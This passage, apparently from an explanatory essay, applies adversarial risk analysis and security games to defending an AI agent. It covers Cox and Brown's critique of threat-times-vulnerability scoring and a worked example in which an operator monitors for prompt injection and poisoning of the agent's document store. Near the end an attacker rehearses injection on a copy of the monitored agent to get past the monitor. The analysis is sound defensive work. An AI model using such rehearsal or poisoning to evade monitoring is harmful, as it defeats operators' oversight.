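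The last suggestion is an easy way to measure an input that could change the choice of defence. If the operator checks 300 predictions and finds no attacks, the 3/n rule suggests that attacks make up no more than about 1% of predictions. About 18 checks with no attacks are enough to rule out a share of 17%. But the sample covers only past attackers, so it is of little use for predicting what attackers will do once the operator changes its defence or somebody publishes a better method.

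Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government face-recognition system and obtained $77 million with false invoices. For this case, Raff and colleagues recommend in-person registration and a cryptographic key rather than a better face classifier. In another of their cases, attackers could fool an antivirus program by adding harmless-looking text to malicious files. A more robust model was one of the few remedies available there, because anybody could buy the program and take it apart. Raff and colleagues studied these cases in retrospect and did not test whether their remedies would have worked.

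A change of this kind can help the operator in the worked example more than better estimates would. Suppose the operator accepts only signed documents into the agent's store, which raises the cost of poisoning from 2 to 30. It can then put all its monitoring on prompt injection, so that attack never succeeds. Poisoning earns the attacker 20 − 30 = −10, so the attacker stays away. This holds even if 30 is an overestimate, as long as the true cost is above 20. But an insider who can sign documents at no cost would earn 20 from poisoning, and the operator would lose 60, compared with the 15.3 it expected to lose before the change. It would therefore be sensible to also require a second person to approve each document.

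Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses depend on. They want other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, because they expect models to eventually become the easiest target for attackers as companies improve their ordinary security.

### Attackers who know more than the defender

A more basic objection is that nobody should assign probabilities to an adaptive attacker's choices at all. Its main target is a formula that US agencies have used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists:

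risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that scoring risks with this formula can misdirect spending. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. One problem is that these factors are often correlated. Suppose an attack on target 1 would succeed on half of all days and fail on the rest, and an attacker strikes on exactly the days when it would succeed. The average threat and the average vulnerability are both 0.5, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successful attack per day, when the true figure is 50%. Target 2, with a constant 0.6 for each, scores 36%, so the formula ranks it above target 1 even though it is safer.

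*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that publishing an estimate can make it false or make it come true. If attackers avoid the attack that experts rank as most likely because they expect the defender to be ready for it, that attack never happens. If attackers are unsure what will work and copy the experts' ranking, the top-ranked attack happens even if the experts chose it at random.

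Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers also do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Defending B looks right if the attacker has no further information and therefore chooses B, but the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. Brown and Cox's numbers imply the following expected deaths.

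| What the attacker can find out | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The experts' estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in every row, yet the probability that the attacker chooses A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3, depending on research the defender cannot see. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means defending both. They also say that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, even if it improves the forecast. The consultant's report on poisoning costs had no value in this sense because it could not change the defender's choice.

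#### The dispute with Ezell and Collins

Ezell and Collins, who defend probabilistic methods, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and complained that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

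Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. Their complaint about scale applies less to security games, since the interval method of Kiekintveld and colleagues has solved games with 10,000 targets. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. That is a good reason to distrust an expert's estimate of how likely an attack is, but a weaker reason to distrust an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, which an operator can test.

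Despite criticism of the formula, the field still mostly defines terrorism risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports.

#### What the criticism means for security games

A security game calculates the attacker's response to each defence, so it does not need a separate estimate of the threat. Cox and his colleagues recommend this approach in a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, favouring models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response and plans around it.

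But a game can still go wrong if the attacker knows more than the modeler assumes. Suppose the attacker in the worked example can rehearse prompt injection on a copy of the monitored agent, at no cost, and learn whether it will work. At x = 0.617 it works with probability 0.153, and the attacker then uses it and succeeds for certain. Otherwise the attacker turns to poisoning. The operator's expected loss is

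0.153 × 100 + 0.847 × 37.0 = 46.7

That loss is three times the 15.3 the operator expected, even though every cost and success probability was correct. The best split against this attacker is x = 0.1, with a loss of 36.0. Before relying on an equilibrium, the operator should therefore consider what an attacker could rehearse, especially if the operator's agent runs on a model that anyone can download.

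The criticism also applies to assigning equal chances to the two poisoning costs, 1 and 3. But as with the share of insiders among attackers, the operator needs only a rough judgment, because x = 0.600 is the better choice whenever the chance that poisoning costs 1 is above 5.7%.
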